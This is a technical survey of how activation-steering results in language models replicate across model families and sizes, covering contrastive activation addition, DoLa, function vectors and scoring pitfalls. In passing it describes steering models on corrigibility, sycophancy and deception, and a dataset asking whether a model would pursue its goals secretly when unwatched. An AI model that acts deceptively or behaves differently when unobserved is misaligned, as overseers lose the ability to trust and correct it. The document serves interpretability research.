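# Reproducing Activation-Steering Results Across Language Model Families and Sizes

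## What a steering result claims and what counts as repeating it

Activation steering is a family of techniques that change a language model's behavior by editing the numbers it computes as it runs. The model's weights, which are set during training, stay the same. For example, to make a chatbot flatter its users less, an experimenter can record how the model's internal state differs between flattering and frank answers, then subtract that difference as the model writes. In 2023, several research groups showed on a handful of fairly small models that such simple edits could shift a model's sentiment, truthfulness or readiness to refuse a request. Whether the same thing happens in other models depends on how one interprets the original claim, and stating that claim requires explaining how steering works in more detail.

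### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It turns each token of the text so far into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes this arrangement as a stream, and the running vector is called the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

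Within each layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. In GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, each token's vector in the stream has 1,600 numbers.

Since each layer passes on information by adding to a shared vector, an experimenter can add to that vector too, and every later layer will compute with the result. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) explains why this might produce something other than garbage. Its hypothesis is that a feature such as "love as opposed to hate" corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that the direction stays roughly the same across many inputs. If so, moving an activation along the direction should strengthen the feature. Successful steering is some evidence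 for the hypothesis, at least in the model and contexts tested.

### Computing a vector and adding it

The most common recipe takes a difference of averages. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, start from multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a behaviour and the other shows its opposite. One question proposes to change the model so that it speaks in more slang, and asks whether it consents. They write out each question twice, once ending in the letter "A" and once in "B", run both versions through the model, and record the activation at the answer letter in a chosen layer. Call the activation for the answer that shows the behaviour h⁺ and the other one h⁻. Subtracting one from the other, and averaging over hundreds of such contrastive pairs, gives the steering vector:

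v = mean(h⁺ − h⁻)

The two texts in a pair differ by a single token, so whatever they share, such as the topic and the wording, should cancel. Then, while the model answers a new prompt, the experimenter goes back to the same layer and replaces each activation h with

h′ = h + αv

where α is the coefficient. A positive coefficient pushes towards the behaviour and a negative one away from it. Panickssery and colleagues make this replacement at every token after the user's prompt.

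An invented model with a stream only two numbers wide shows the arithmetic. Suppose three contrastive pairs give these activations:

| Pair | h⁺ | h⁻ | h⁺ − h⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| 2 | (4, 3) | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |
| 3 | (2, 2) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |

The average difference is v = (2, 0). The first number changes with the behaviour every time, while the second varies for reasons specific to each question, and those variations cancel out in the average. If a new prompt produces the activation (1, 3), a coefficient of 1 changes it to (3, 3), a coefficient of 2 to (5, 3), and a coefficient of −1 to (−1, 3).

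Using the first pair alone would have given (2, −1), which also changes the second number. Turner and colleagues accept that risk in their method, ActAdd, which subtracts the activations for one short prompt from those for another (for example, "Love" minus "Hate") and adds the result near the start of the user's prompt. Panickssery and colleagues use many pairs to reduce this noise.

The example also shows a weakness of plain addition. The same coefficient that moves (1, 3) to (3, 3) moves an activation already at (3, 3) to (5, 3). *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) objects that the formula ignores how much of the behaviour is already present, so the coefficient doesn't fully determine how the steered model behaves. Coefficients also aren't directly comparable between models, because vectors and activations differ in length. Later comparisons therefore use relative strength,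 the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the activation.

A steering result is a claim with many parts. For example, Panickssery and colleagues added a vector for corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction) at layer 13 of Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. On 50 questions not used to build the vector, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with a coefficient of 1 and 0.45 with a coefficient of −1. The layer and the coefficient together are the operating point. A result with a different operating point, model or scoring method is strictly a different claim.

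The same set of results shows why this precision matters. Adding the vector to the 13B model lowered its score for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, from 0.63 to 0.60, when it should have raised it. In free-form answers from the 7B model, rated by GPT-4, adding the vector raised the average sycophancy score from 0.58 to 1.26. The claim "Steering controls sycophancy in Llama 2" is therefore true of the second result but not the first.

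Most steering papers also claim that the edit leaves the model otherwise intact. Panickssery and colleagues checked this for the 13B model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63 before steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 after it, depending on the vector and its sign. A replication that produces the same change in behaviour but a larger loss of general ability has repeated only part of the result.

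### Other ways to intervene

Several related methods come up under the same name, and a result for one of them isn't automatically a result for the others.

In inference-time intervention, Li and colleagues shift the outputs of only some attention heads. They train a simple classifier, or probe, on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, and choose the heads whose probes do best (48 in their main setting).

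*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) uses several methods, so anyone repeating its result has to choose one. The first adds a fixed vector, extracted from the differences between paired activations by principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which data vary most. The second computes a new "contrast vector" for every input. The third fine-tunes small added weight matrices instead of adding a vector. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the paper's 13B chat model scored 35.9% unsteered, 42.4% with the fixed vector, 54.0% with contrast vectors and 47.5% with the matrices.

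Function vectors and task vectors both come from in-context learning, where a model learns a task from a few worked examples in its prompt. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task that can trigger it in a prompt with no examples. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, argue that the model compresses the examples into a single vector. According to *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026), the practical difference is that function vectors are extracted from chosen heads and task vectors from the residual stream.

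A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a very long list, ideally ones with a recognisable meaning. Experimenters can steer along a feature's direction or use features to determine when to steer. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does the latter. It adds a vector to change the output language, but only at tokens where features specific to the relevant language are active.

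Finally, a steering vector can be learned by an optimiser that adjusts it step by step until the model produces the desired output. Turner and colleagues contrast this with their own method, which needs only two runs of the model for each vector instead of a new round of optimisation.

### Four things that pass for reproduction

When someone reports that a steering result "did not replicate", they may have done any of four quite different things.

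The narrowest kind of repetition is rerunning the same code on the same model, which tests whether the published record is complete and correct. Turner and colleagues did some of this for their own work. They generated their examples with one random seed, then checked two more, and they repeated the examples at sampling settings picked by an outside researcher who didn't know theirs. They had more trouble with other people's work. They could not reproduce a toxicity score of 0.043 that an earlier paper had reported for a competing method, and their unsteered baseline for sentiment disagreed with the published one. They also had to measure fluency with the successor to OpenAI's davinci-001, because the original model, which an earlier group had used, no longer existed.

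Small discrepancies are normal even without steering. For example, Li and colleagues measured the original LLaMA-7B at 30.5% on TruthfulQA's main score, where its developers had reported 29%. A larger discrepancy at this level points to a missing setting, a change in software or in the scoring model, chance variation in a small sample, or a mistake. Neither a failure nor a success at this level is evidence about other models.

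Recipe transfer means repeating the whole procedure on a new model, including extracting a new vector there. This is what most people mean when they ask whether a method "works on" another model. Turner and colleagues tried ActAdd on Llama-1-13B after GPT-2-XL. The vectors for praise and love still worked, but the vectors for anger and for not talking about people getting hurt did not. A vector meant to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome also failed, and the steered model still placed it in Paris.

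What does that failure show? Less than it seems to, I think most readers would agree once they see the settings.

All three unsuccessful vectors were added at the layer and coefficient that had worked on GPT-2-XL. Layer 24, used for the Eiffel Tower vector, is halfway through GPT-2-XL's 48 layers but three-fifths of the way through Llama-1-13B's 40. A fair test on a new model therefore repeats the search for a layer and coefficient instead of reusing the original values. If that search also fails, the pairs may not elicit the behaviour in the new model, the score may not detect it, or the model may have no single direction for it.

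Recipe transfer also succeeds by degrees, and how well an effect carries over to another model can depend on the test. Turner and colleagues applied their love-minus-hate vector to OPT-6.7B and Llama-3-8B. Measured toxicity fell from 0.134 to 0.112 in OPT but only from 0.114 to 0.108 in Llama 3, which was less toxic to begin with. When the task was to continue a negative film review positively, the success rate rose more in Llama 3, by 25 percentage points compared with 12 in OPT.

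Vector transfer carries a vector from one model into another. In general nobody can do this directly, because the two streams may have different widths and, even at equal width, the numbers mean different things. Suppose a second two-number model keeps the invented behaviour in its second number, on a scale twice as large. Adding (2, 0) there changes something irrelevant. The experimenter needs a map between the models, and *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes the usual way to get one: run the same neutral text through both models and fit

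h_B ≈ M h_A + b

by regression, where h_A and h_B are the two models' activations. A steering vector is a difference between activations, so the offset b cancels and the vector to add in the second model is Mv. In the example, M swaps the two numbers and doubles the one that carries the behaviour, and (2, 0) becomes (0, 4).

Such transfers have worked within model families. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) moved vectors from the 1B and 3B Llama 3 models into the 8B one, where most of them had similar effects. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also steered larger models with vectors from smaller ones, and in a Gemma model it got better results by mapping sparse-autoencoder coefficients than by mapping the activations themselves. *VERS* (2026) covers the widest range of sizes. Its direction from Qwen3 1.7B shortened the reasoning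 of every larger Qwen3 model tested, up to 235 billion parameters, with the strength tuned separately for each. Panickssery and colleagues steered Meta's Llama 2 7B chat model with vectors from the base model it was trained from, without needing a map.

A failed vector transfer may mean that the map between the two models is poor, or that they encode the behaviour along directions that don't correspond. It doesn't show that the second model is hard to steer. Testing that requires extracting a vector from the second model and trying it there, which is recipe transfer.

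In the loosest sense, reproducing a result means reaching the same conclusion by another method. For example, Zou and colleagues used their own templates and extraction method to make a 13B Llama 2 chat model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome while still placing the Louvre in Paris. This supports the general idea that adding a direction can override a stored fact. It doesn't show that the ActAdd recipe works on Llama-1-13B, since both the method and the model were different.

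Failures in this sense are the hardest to interpret, because the second method may be weaker. Li and colleagues compared several directions on the same model and the same test, tuning the strength for each. The baseline score was 30.5%. The difference between average true and false activations raised it to 42.3%, the probe's direction to 34.8%, and a random direction to 31.2%. Someone who tried only the probe's direction would have found just over a third of the gain and might well have called the original result exaggerated.

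### Which models the founding papers steered

Four papers supply most of the methods and many of the claims that later researchers try to repeat. The table lists the models steered in each paper. Other papers often cite Panickssery and colleagues as "Rimsky et al.", after the first author's earlier surname.

| Paper | What the authors edited | Models steered | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Residual stream, one prompt pair per vector | GPT-2-XL, GPT-J, OPT, Llama 3, Llama 1 | 1.5B, 6B, 6.7B, 8B, 13B |
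| Li and colleagues | Selected attention heads | LLaMA, and Alpaca and Vicuna, two models tuned from it | 7B |
| Zou and colleagues | Activations at several layers, or small added weight matrices | Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna | 7B, 13B |
| Panickssery and colleagues | Residual stream, many pairs per vector | Llama 2 Chat | 7B, 13B |

These models are now old and small, and three of the four papers steered only Llama models and their descendants. Turner and colleagues covered more families, but they ran different experiments on different models. They tested topic control mainly on GPT-2-XL, tested toxicity and sentiment on OPT and Llama 3, and gave a few sample completions from Llama 1. Llama 3 came out in 2024, so its results belong to a later revision of the paper.

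No model in the table has more than 13 billion parameters. Zou and colleagues used the activations of Llama 2 Chat 70B to pick out true answers on TruthfulQA with up to 69.8% accuracy. They were reading the model rather than steering it, though, and they warn that a direction good for reading may be no use for control. Panickssery and colleagues wrote in their introduction that the effects of steering methods still needed robust verification across models and behaviours, which was left to the larger re-tests that followed.

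## What happened when published methods were run on more models

Two later studies checked whether steering holds up across models and behaviours. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, ran the method of Panickssery and colleagues on 40 datasets but concentrated on two models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, ran three other methods on up to 36 models but only a few kinds of task. Both found steering much less dependable than the original papers suggest. They explain this differently, which matters to anyone whose replication has just failed, because the problem could lie in the new model or in the behaviour and the examples that define it.

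### DoLa on ten models

DoLa is a borderline case of steering. It changes how the model turns activations into a next token without changing the activations themselves, but it relies on a similar kind of claim about what happens inside the model.

A language model normally converts only its final layer's vector into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's vector, which gives a rough idea of what the model would predict if it stopped there. In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) used it on LLaMA-7B and found that predictions of names and dates often kept changing in the last few layers, while predictions of easy words settled by the middle layers. They inferred that late layers add factual knowledge, so a token whose probability rises late should get a higher score.

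At each step, DoLa compares the final layer's probabilities with those from a set of earlier layers and picks the earlier layer that differs most. If q_L is the final layer's distribution and q_P the earlier one, each token x gets the score

F(x) = log q_L(x) − log q_P(x)

A softmax then turns the scores into a new set of probabilities that add up to 1. DoLa also discards tokens to which the final layer gives a low probability (in the original, less than a tenth of the top token's). Otherwise, a token whose probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million would get a very high score.

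Chuang and colleagues illustrate the idea with the capital of Washington State. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the final layer gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.5 and "Olympia" 0.4, while the earlier layer gives them 0.5 and 0.1. The ratio of final to earlier probability is 1 for Seattle and 4 for Olympia. If only these two tokens remain, normalizing the ratios gives new probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the model correctly answers "Olympia".

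In the original tests, DoLa raised the share of free-form TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points on four sizes of Llama 1. The DoLa paper's appendices also report a large gain on MPT-7B (from 26.6% to 46.0%) and a failure on GPT-2 Medium, which Chuang and colleagues attribute to the model's small size. Da Silva and colleagues are therefore not quite right to say that the paper reported results only for Llama 1.

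Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models from seven families, counting each generation of Llama as its own family. They used the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA because the free-form version needs a GPT-3-based scorer that OpenAI no longer offers. They also used FACTOR, which tests whether the model gives the true continuation of a news passage a higher probability than false ones. In the table, MC1 is how often the model gives the single correct answer the highest probability, and MC2 is the total share of probability it gives to the correct answers. Each cell shows the score without DoLa, then with it.

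| Model | MC1 | MC2 | FACTOR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.26 → 0.32 | 0.41 → 0.52 | 58 → 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.23 → 0.26 | 0.37 → 0.52 | 51 → 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.43 → 0.44 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.49 → 0.49 | 76 → 76 |
| Mistral v0.1 7B | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.48 → 0.48 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.40 → 0.40 | 67 → 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.39 → 0.37 | 0.58 → 0.51 | 69 → 68 |
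| Llama 2 70B | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.54 → 0.54 | 83 → 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.35 → 0.35 | 0.56 → 0.56 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.44 → 0.39 | 0.63 → 0.46 | 82 → 82 |

Only Llama 1 7B gains on everything. These figures are also generous because Da Silva and colleagues tried four layer ranges and six plausibility thresholds for each model and reported the best MC1.

MC2 falls sharply for Qwen 2 72B partly because the setting with the best MC1 was bad for MC2. Other settings reached 0.60, which is still below the unsteered 0.63. For Qwen 2 7B, the paper's appendix shows a small gain where the main table shows a loss, because the appendix lists a lower unsteered score. This is probably a copying error, because all three unsteered scores in the appendix match, to four decimal places, DoLa's scores with a different range of layers. The unsteered scores of the 70B Llama models also differ by about 0.02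 between the two tables, so differences of that size shouldn't be treated as meaningful.

### The missing softmax

Chuang and colleagues originally reported an MC2 of 0.64 for Llama 1 7B, compared with 0.52 in the table. Half of the published gain came from how they scored the answers.

To score an answer in a multiple-choice test, an evaluator usually adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. A log-probability is never above zero, so an extra token can't raise the total. For this one test, Chuang and colleagues left out the softmax and added up the F values directly. Da Silva and colleagues found that these values were all positive, so every extra token raised the total. A two-token answer scoring 1.5 per token gets 3, while a five-token answer scoring 1 per token gets 5 and wins. In some TruthfulQA questions, the right answer is also the longest.

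Chuang and colleagues disclosed in the original paper's appendix that they had left out the softmax because the method performed better that way, with an MC2 score of 63.8% without it and 52.2% with it. MC1 hardly depended on the softmax (32.2% and 31.9%). They correctly pointed out that both versions beat the unsteered model, but they had no explanation for why an incomplete formula should do better.

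Da Silva and colleagues ran the experiment without DoLa. They took the ordinary final-layer scores, shifted them so that all were positive, added 20 to each, and skipped the softmax. Llama 1 7B's MC2 rose to 0.62, as it did in their runs of DoLa without the softmax, even though no layers had been contrasted.

This kind of error can make a result look more reproducible than it is. Without the softmax, DoLa appeared to raise MC2 on eight of the ten models, for example from 0.43 to 0.62 on Llama 2 7B and from 0.40 to 0.61 on OLMo 7B. With the softmax, MC2 clearly rose only on Llama 1 7B and Pythia. Someone who reused the original scoring code on a new model would probably have reported a successful replication.

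Even the corrected gain on Llama 1 7B isn't entirely settled. Da Silva and colleagues got their MC1 of 0.318 with the plausibility filter switched off. With the filter at its original threshold of one tenth, they got 0.255, about the same as the unsteered model's 0.257. Chuang and colleagues report 0.319 and give one tenth as their threshold. The two groups may have scored discarded tokens differently. The formula gives such a token a score of minus infinity, which rules out any answer containing it, whereas Chuang and colleagues used −1000 to avoid this problem.

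### Why the contrast gave so little

Da Silva and colleagues blame the assumption that a model's factual knowledge builds up gradually over its layers. They used the logit lens to track the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions at every layer. Both probabilities stayed low through most of the layers, then rose sharply at the same layer.

The Washington example shows why that makes DoLa fail. Suppose the earlier layer gives both "Seattle" and "Olympia" a probability of 0.01. Their probabilities then grow by factors of 50 and 40, to 0.50 and 0.40 in the final layer. DoLa scores the two words by these factors, which gives them new probabilities of 0.56 and 0.44. The ratio between them is the same as in the final layer, so the model still answers Seattle.

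The explanation fits the many rows in the table where nothing changes, but it accounts less well for why Llama 1 and Pythia were different. Da Silva and colleagues looked for the cause and didn't find it. One idea was that newer models go through a second stage of pretraining on better text, which might produce the late jump. They checked versions of OLMo saved at different points in training and found the jump already there after 100 billion tokens, long before any second stage. They also found no pattern in the models' layer counts, head counts, vocabularies or other design features. They say they lacked the resources for controlled experiments.

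Their test also left out free-form answers, which had provided some of the best evidence for DoLa. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) partly fills that gap with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using another language model as the judge. The best of seven DoLa layer settings scored 60.0% on 200 questions, against 61.0% with ordinary decoding. The best setting of inference-time intervention, the attention-head method of Li and colleagues, scored 56% on 100 questions, against 58% without it. These samples are too small to rule out a modest gain, though a gain of 12 points would have been hard to miss. Sun also had to write a new version of DoLa because the official code doesn't run on Llama 3.

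### Function vectors and task vectors on 36 models

The other two methods in *Steering off Course* do edit activations. Both are meant to store a task that a model has learned from examples in its prompt, such as answering "big" with "small" after seeing "hot, cold" and "tall, short".

To build a function vector, the experimenter first records each attention head's average output over many prompts for the task, each containing ten examples. To find which heads matter, the experimenter shuffles the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task, replaces one head's output at a time with its recorded average, and measures how much the probability of the correct answer rises. The function vector v is the sum of the average outputs of the n heads that raise it most. The experimenter then adds v to the residual stream at one layer.

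The task-vector method is simpler. The experimenter takes the activation v at one layer from a prompt with five examples and uses it to entirely replace the activation at the same layer in a prompt with no examples, so that h′ = v.

Da Silva and colleagues tested 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to about 70 billion parameters. Software changes kept Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 out of the task-vector tests. The 11 tasks covered antonyms, past tenses, capital cities, and single-word translation between English and four other languages in both directions. They tried every layer for both task vectors and function vectors. For function vectors, they also tried eight numbers of heads, from 2 to 1,024, and eight coefficients, from 0.5 to 64, which gives about 2,000 combinations per task for a model with 32 layers.

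The reference point was the same model's accuracy with five real examples in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of model-task pairs that reached a given fraction of that accuracy.

| Method | At least half | At least 75% | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, full search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
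| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Function vectors came within 10% of the five-example accuracy in a fifth of cases at default settings and in about half with the search. Much of the apparent failure to transfer therefore came from poorly chosen settings.

The default settings may also have put some models at a disadvantage. Da Silva and colleagues used 2 or 16 heads for models with up to 14 billion parameters. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) reports that Todd and colleagues released sets of 100 heads for Llama 2 7B and 13B, and it uses 100 heads for its own function vectors on each of three Llama 3 models.

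However, the figures after the search overstate how well the method works. Da Silva and colleagues tested each function vector on 50 word pairs and took the best score from the whole search. They describe no separate data for choosing the settings, and the best of 2,000 noisy scores will be partly luck. Even so, about a quarter of the pairings never reached half of the five-example accuracy, which is hard to explain by poor tuning.

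The failures were scattered across models and tasks. Function vectors did especially badly on Gemma 2 27B, and in many models they couldn't trigger translation out of English. Task vectors worked well on GPT-J, one of the models in the original study, but failed on many of the same tasks in Qwen 2 7B. Task vectors worked reasonably well on all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Chat-style training after pretraining tended to help function vectors and hurt task vectors.

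Da Silva and colleagues trace this problem, too, to an assumption, namely that a handful of attention heads carry the task. The assumption held up well in GPT-J, where a function vector made from 2 of the model's 448 heads did almost as well as any other at naming capitals. In Mistral v0.3 7B, the vector had no effect on the same task until it included 128 of 1,024 heads, and accuracy kept improving up to 512.

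This is strong evidence against the assumption as a general rule, but weaker evidence against the method, because the Mistral vector did work once it included more heads. A replicator who stopped at ten heads, where GPT-J had levelled off, would have recorded a complete failure on Mistral.

### One method on forty datasets

Tan and colleagues tested contrastive activation addition, a method from Panickssery and colleagues, on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Most of their 40 datasets come from a large collection of test questions written by a language model. One dataset is meant to show whether a model believes that no humans are watching it. The model is asked whether it would agree that it could pursue its goals better by working in secret, with "Yes" and "No" as options (A) and (B). They extracted vectors from 40% of each dataset, used 10% to choose settings and tested on the remaining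 half. The best layer was nearly always layer 13 in Llama and layer 21 in Qwen.

They measured behaviour by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the answer showing the behaviour minus its score for the other answer. They varied the coefficient from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line to the logit differences, and used its slope as the measure of steerability. If the difference goes from −1 to 0.5 to 2 as the coefficient goes from −1 to 0 to 1, the steerability is 1.5. If it goes from 0.8 to 0.5 to 0.2, the steerability is −0.3, which means steering pushes the model the wrong way.

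Earlier papers had mostly averaged over inputs. Tan and colleagues calculated a slope for each question separately and found that the slopes varied widely within every behaviour they tested. Some questions were "anti-steerable", meaning that their slopes were negative and the vector moved the model in the wrong direction. In several datasets this was true of almost half the questions. The average effect on such a dataset can still be positive, because large movements in the right direction outweigh small ones in the wrong direction. A vector for accepting changes to a neutral goal did well, with most questions clustered around a high slope. The questions about short-sightedness over rewards split into two groups that responded quite differently.

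The choice of layer probably doesn't explain the poor results. When the layer search was repeated on the datasets where steering had worked worst, the best layer was almost always the one already used.

Part of the spread came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had paired the behaviour with "A" as often as with "B", so a vector should not have encoded a preference for one letter. Even so, models were easier to steer on many datasets when the target answer had a particular letter, and which letter varied by dataset. Models were also generally easier to steer towards "Yes" than "No". These two biases explain much of the variation between questions in some datasets, which is a problem for scoring as well as for steering, but most of the variation in other datasets remains unexplained.

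They also tested whether vectors still worked when the prompt changed. They extracted vectors under a standard system prompt, then added an instruction for or against the behaviour to the user's message (such as "You believe you are being watched by humans"). In a harder version, the system prompt used for extraction encouraged the behaviour and the user's message at test time discouraged it, or the other way round. Datasets whose vectors steered well before the change mostly had vectors that steered well after it. The rank correlation between the two orderings of datasets was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means unrelated ones. Steering was weaker on average under the changed prompts, particularly in Qwen.

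Vectors also tended to carry over better between prompts under which the unsteered model behaved similarly, though the correlation was weak (0.26 for Llama and 0.46 for Qwen, in absolute value). This is a drawback because people mainly steer a model to make it do something it wouldn't otherwise do.

Most importantly for replication, the datasets that were easy to steer in Llama tended to be easy to steer in Qwen too, with a rank correlation of 0.77 under the original prompts and 0.59 under the changed ones. An appendix adds Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B, and every pair of models was again highly correlated. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset rather than the model.

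A rank correlation compares the order of the slopes and ignores their sizes. If three behaviours had slopes of 3, 2 and 1 in one model and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in another, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even though the effects in the second model were one-tenth as large. The correlation therefore supports predictions about which behaviours will steer best in a new model, but not about how strongly.

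Each behaviour had only one dataset of questions, so a behaviour that steers badly may be hard to steer in general, or its questions may be poorly written. Tan and colleagues mention both possibilities and a third, that the model represents the behaviour as several different ones.

### Is the model or the dataset at fault?

The two papers seem to contradict each other. Da Silva and colleagues found that results changed from model to model and concluded that the methods rest on false assumptions about how models work. Tan and colleagues found that different models tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours, so they looked for an explanation in the behaviours and the data.

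Much of the conflict disappears when the methods are considered separately. DoLa relies on facts emerging gradually over the layers, and function vectors, as originally described, rely on a few heads carrying the task. Contrastive activation addition instead depends on the behaviour corresponding to a direction that is roughly the same for different inputs, which *Steering off Course* didn't test. The paper's results therefore give no direct reason to expect a sycophancy vector to fail on a new model.

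The designs also made each group likely to find what it found. A study with two main models can show little about differences between models, and one with 11 tasks, eight of them translation, can show little about differences between tasks. The groups also scored steering differently. Tan and colleagues' slope counts any shift towards the target answer, even one too small to change which answer the model picks, while Da Silva and colleagues counted a success only when the right word became the model's top choice. A vector that shifts two models equally could easily pass the slope test in both but the accuracy test in only one.

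The two studies still partly disagree. If steerability were mainly a property of the task for function vectors as well, the same tasks should fail in most models. Translation out of English did fail in most models, but Da Silva and colleagues otherwise saw almost no pattern in where function vectors worked. Calculating rank correlations between models from their results would put the two studies on the same scale. Until someone does, the safest reading is that Tan and colleagues' conclusion applies to their own method, on multiple-choice questions.

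Later work on steering vectors mostly supports the view that reliability depends on the behaviour being steered. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors with seven types of prompt. All seven had a positive effect on average, but the effects varied a lot between inputs and were often the opposite of what was intended. They attribute this unreliability to the model not representing the behaviour as a coherent direction. This partly reconciles the view that reliability depends on the behaviour with the view that it depends on the model, since whether such a direction exists could depend on both.

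Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and had GPT-4.1 rate the answers from 0 to 100. Personality traits averaged 90.8 and misaligned behaviours such as deception 71.3, while imitations of public figures such as Marie Curie averaged only 51.4. They suggest that steering can amplify a disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person. This is plausible, but results from one model can't establish whether the same ordering would appear in others. The scores also don't measure change from the unsteered model, so a high score may partly reflect how the model answers without steering.

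Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested the dataset explanation more rigorously. They found that steerability is associated with how cleanly the activations for the two kinds of example separate, even after they controlled for the layer and the dataset. Bas and Novak found no such relationship. If Bhattarai and Alhanai are right, a measurable property of the model's activations helps account for steerability, in addition to the choice of dataset.

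A third possible cause of failure, which neither of the big re-tests examined closely, is the choice of text and token position from which the vector's activations are taken. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) varied only this choice on three chat models, keeping the intervention fixed, and success changed substantially in four families of tasks. In all three models, the best vectors came from the point where the model is just about to produce the behaviour, and it mattered less whether the behaviour already appeared in the text. A vector can therefore fail on a suitable model, for a steerable behaviour, because the experimenter read the activations in the wrong place.

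Other effects have also held up across models, usually when the experimenters retuned the settings for each model. The reasoning-shortening direction in *VERS* worked on every larger model tested, all from the Qwen3 family. Tan and colleagues' ranking of behaviours held across three families and sizes from 2 to 70 billion parameters. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) is better designed to separate the explanations than either of the big re-tests. It steers the output language at every layer, in many models of different sizes and for many language pairs, and compares two ways of computing the vector at equal strength.

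When a single replication fails, Tan and colleagues' ranking can help narrow down the cause with less work. The experimenter can use the same code on the new model to steer a behaviour that has worked well in several others, such as willingness to accept a neutral change of goal. If that works and the target behaviour doesn't, the problem is more likely to be the behaviour or its examples. If neither works, the problem is probably in the code, the settings or the model, and rerunning the code on the original model will at least show whether the code is at fault.

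## Extracting a steering vector in each new model

Most experimenters repeat a steering result on a new model by rerunning the original extraction script with a different model name. The script usually finishes without an error and saves a vector of the right size even if, for example, the prompts reached the model in an unfamiliar format or the script recorded the activation at a bracket instead of the answer.

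### What can change without an error message

The contrastive pairs are the easiest part to keep fixed, and their exact form seems to matter less than one might expect. The seven types of prompt that Braun and colleagues tried on 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat differed in whether they included the answer, an instruction for or against the behaviour, and five worked examples. None steered consistently better than the others, yet the vectors often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.)

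*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis from the same project, also compared the vectors question by question. A behaviour that steered well with one prompt type usually steered well with the others, but the effects on individual questions agreed much less across prompt types, and for some they were negatively correlated. Rewriting the pairs to suit a new model may therefore preserve the average effect but change which inputs are anti-steerable.

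Chat templates cause trouble more often. Developers train each chat model on conversations in a fixed format, with special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Qwen2.5's template adds a default system prompt when the experimenter supplies none. Gemma 2's has no place for a system prompt, so those instructions have to go in the user's message. These differences mostly cancel in the subtraction, but the template also determines which token comes last, and many scripts read the activation there. That token may be a line break after the marker that opens the model's turn if the script applies the template, or the question mark at the end of the prompt if it doesn't.

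Tokenisers cause a similar problem. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) found that Mistral 7B's tokeniser splits a digit into a space marker and the digit itself. The code took the first token as the answer, so it used the space marker instead of the digit. After Billa switched it to the last token, Mistral got 64.5% of the arithmetic prompts right and steered much like the other models. On Pythia, "mammal" and "inedible" each took several tokens, so Billa dropped two of the 25 concepts. An average over the remaining 23 isn't quite comparable with an average over all 25.

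The same thing can happen with multiple-choice letters. A script that reads the second-to-last token of "(A)" finds the letter if the tokeniser separates both brackets, but not if it keeps "A)" together. Printing the tokens of one pair for each model and marking the recorded position catches most of these mistakes.

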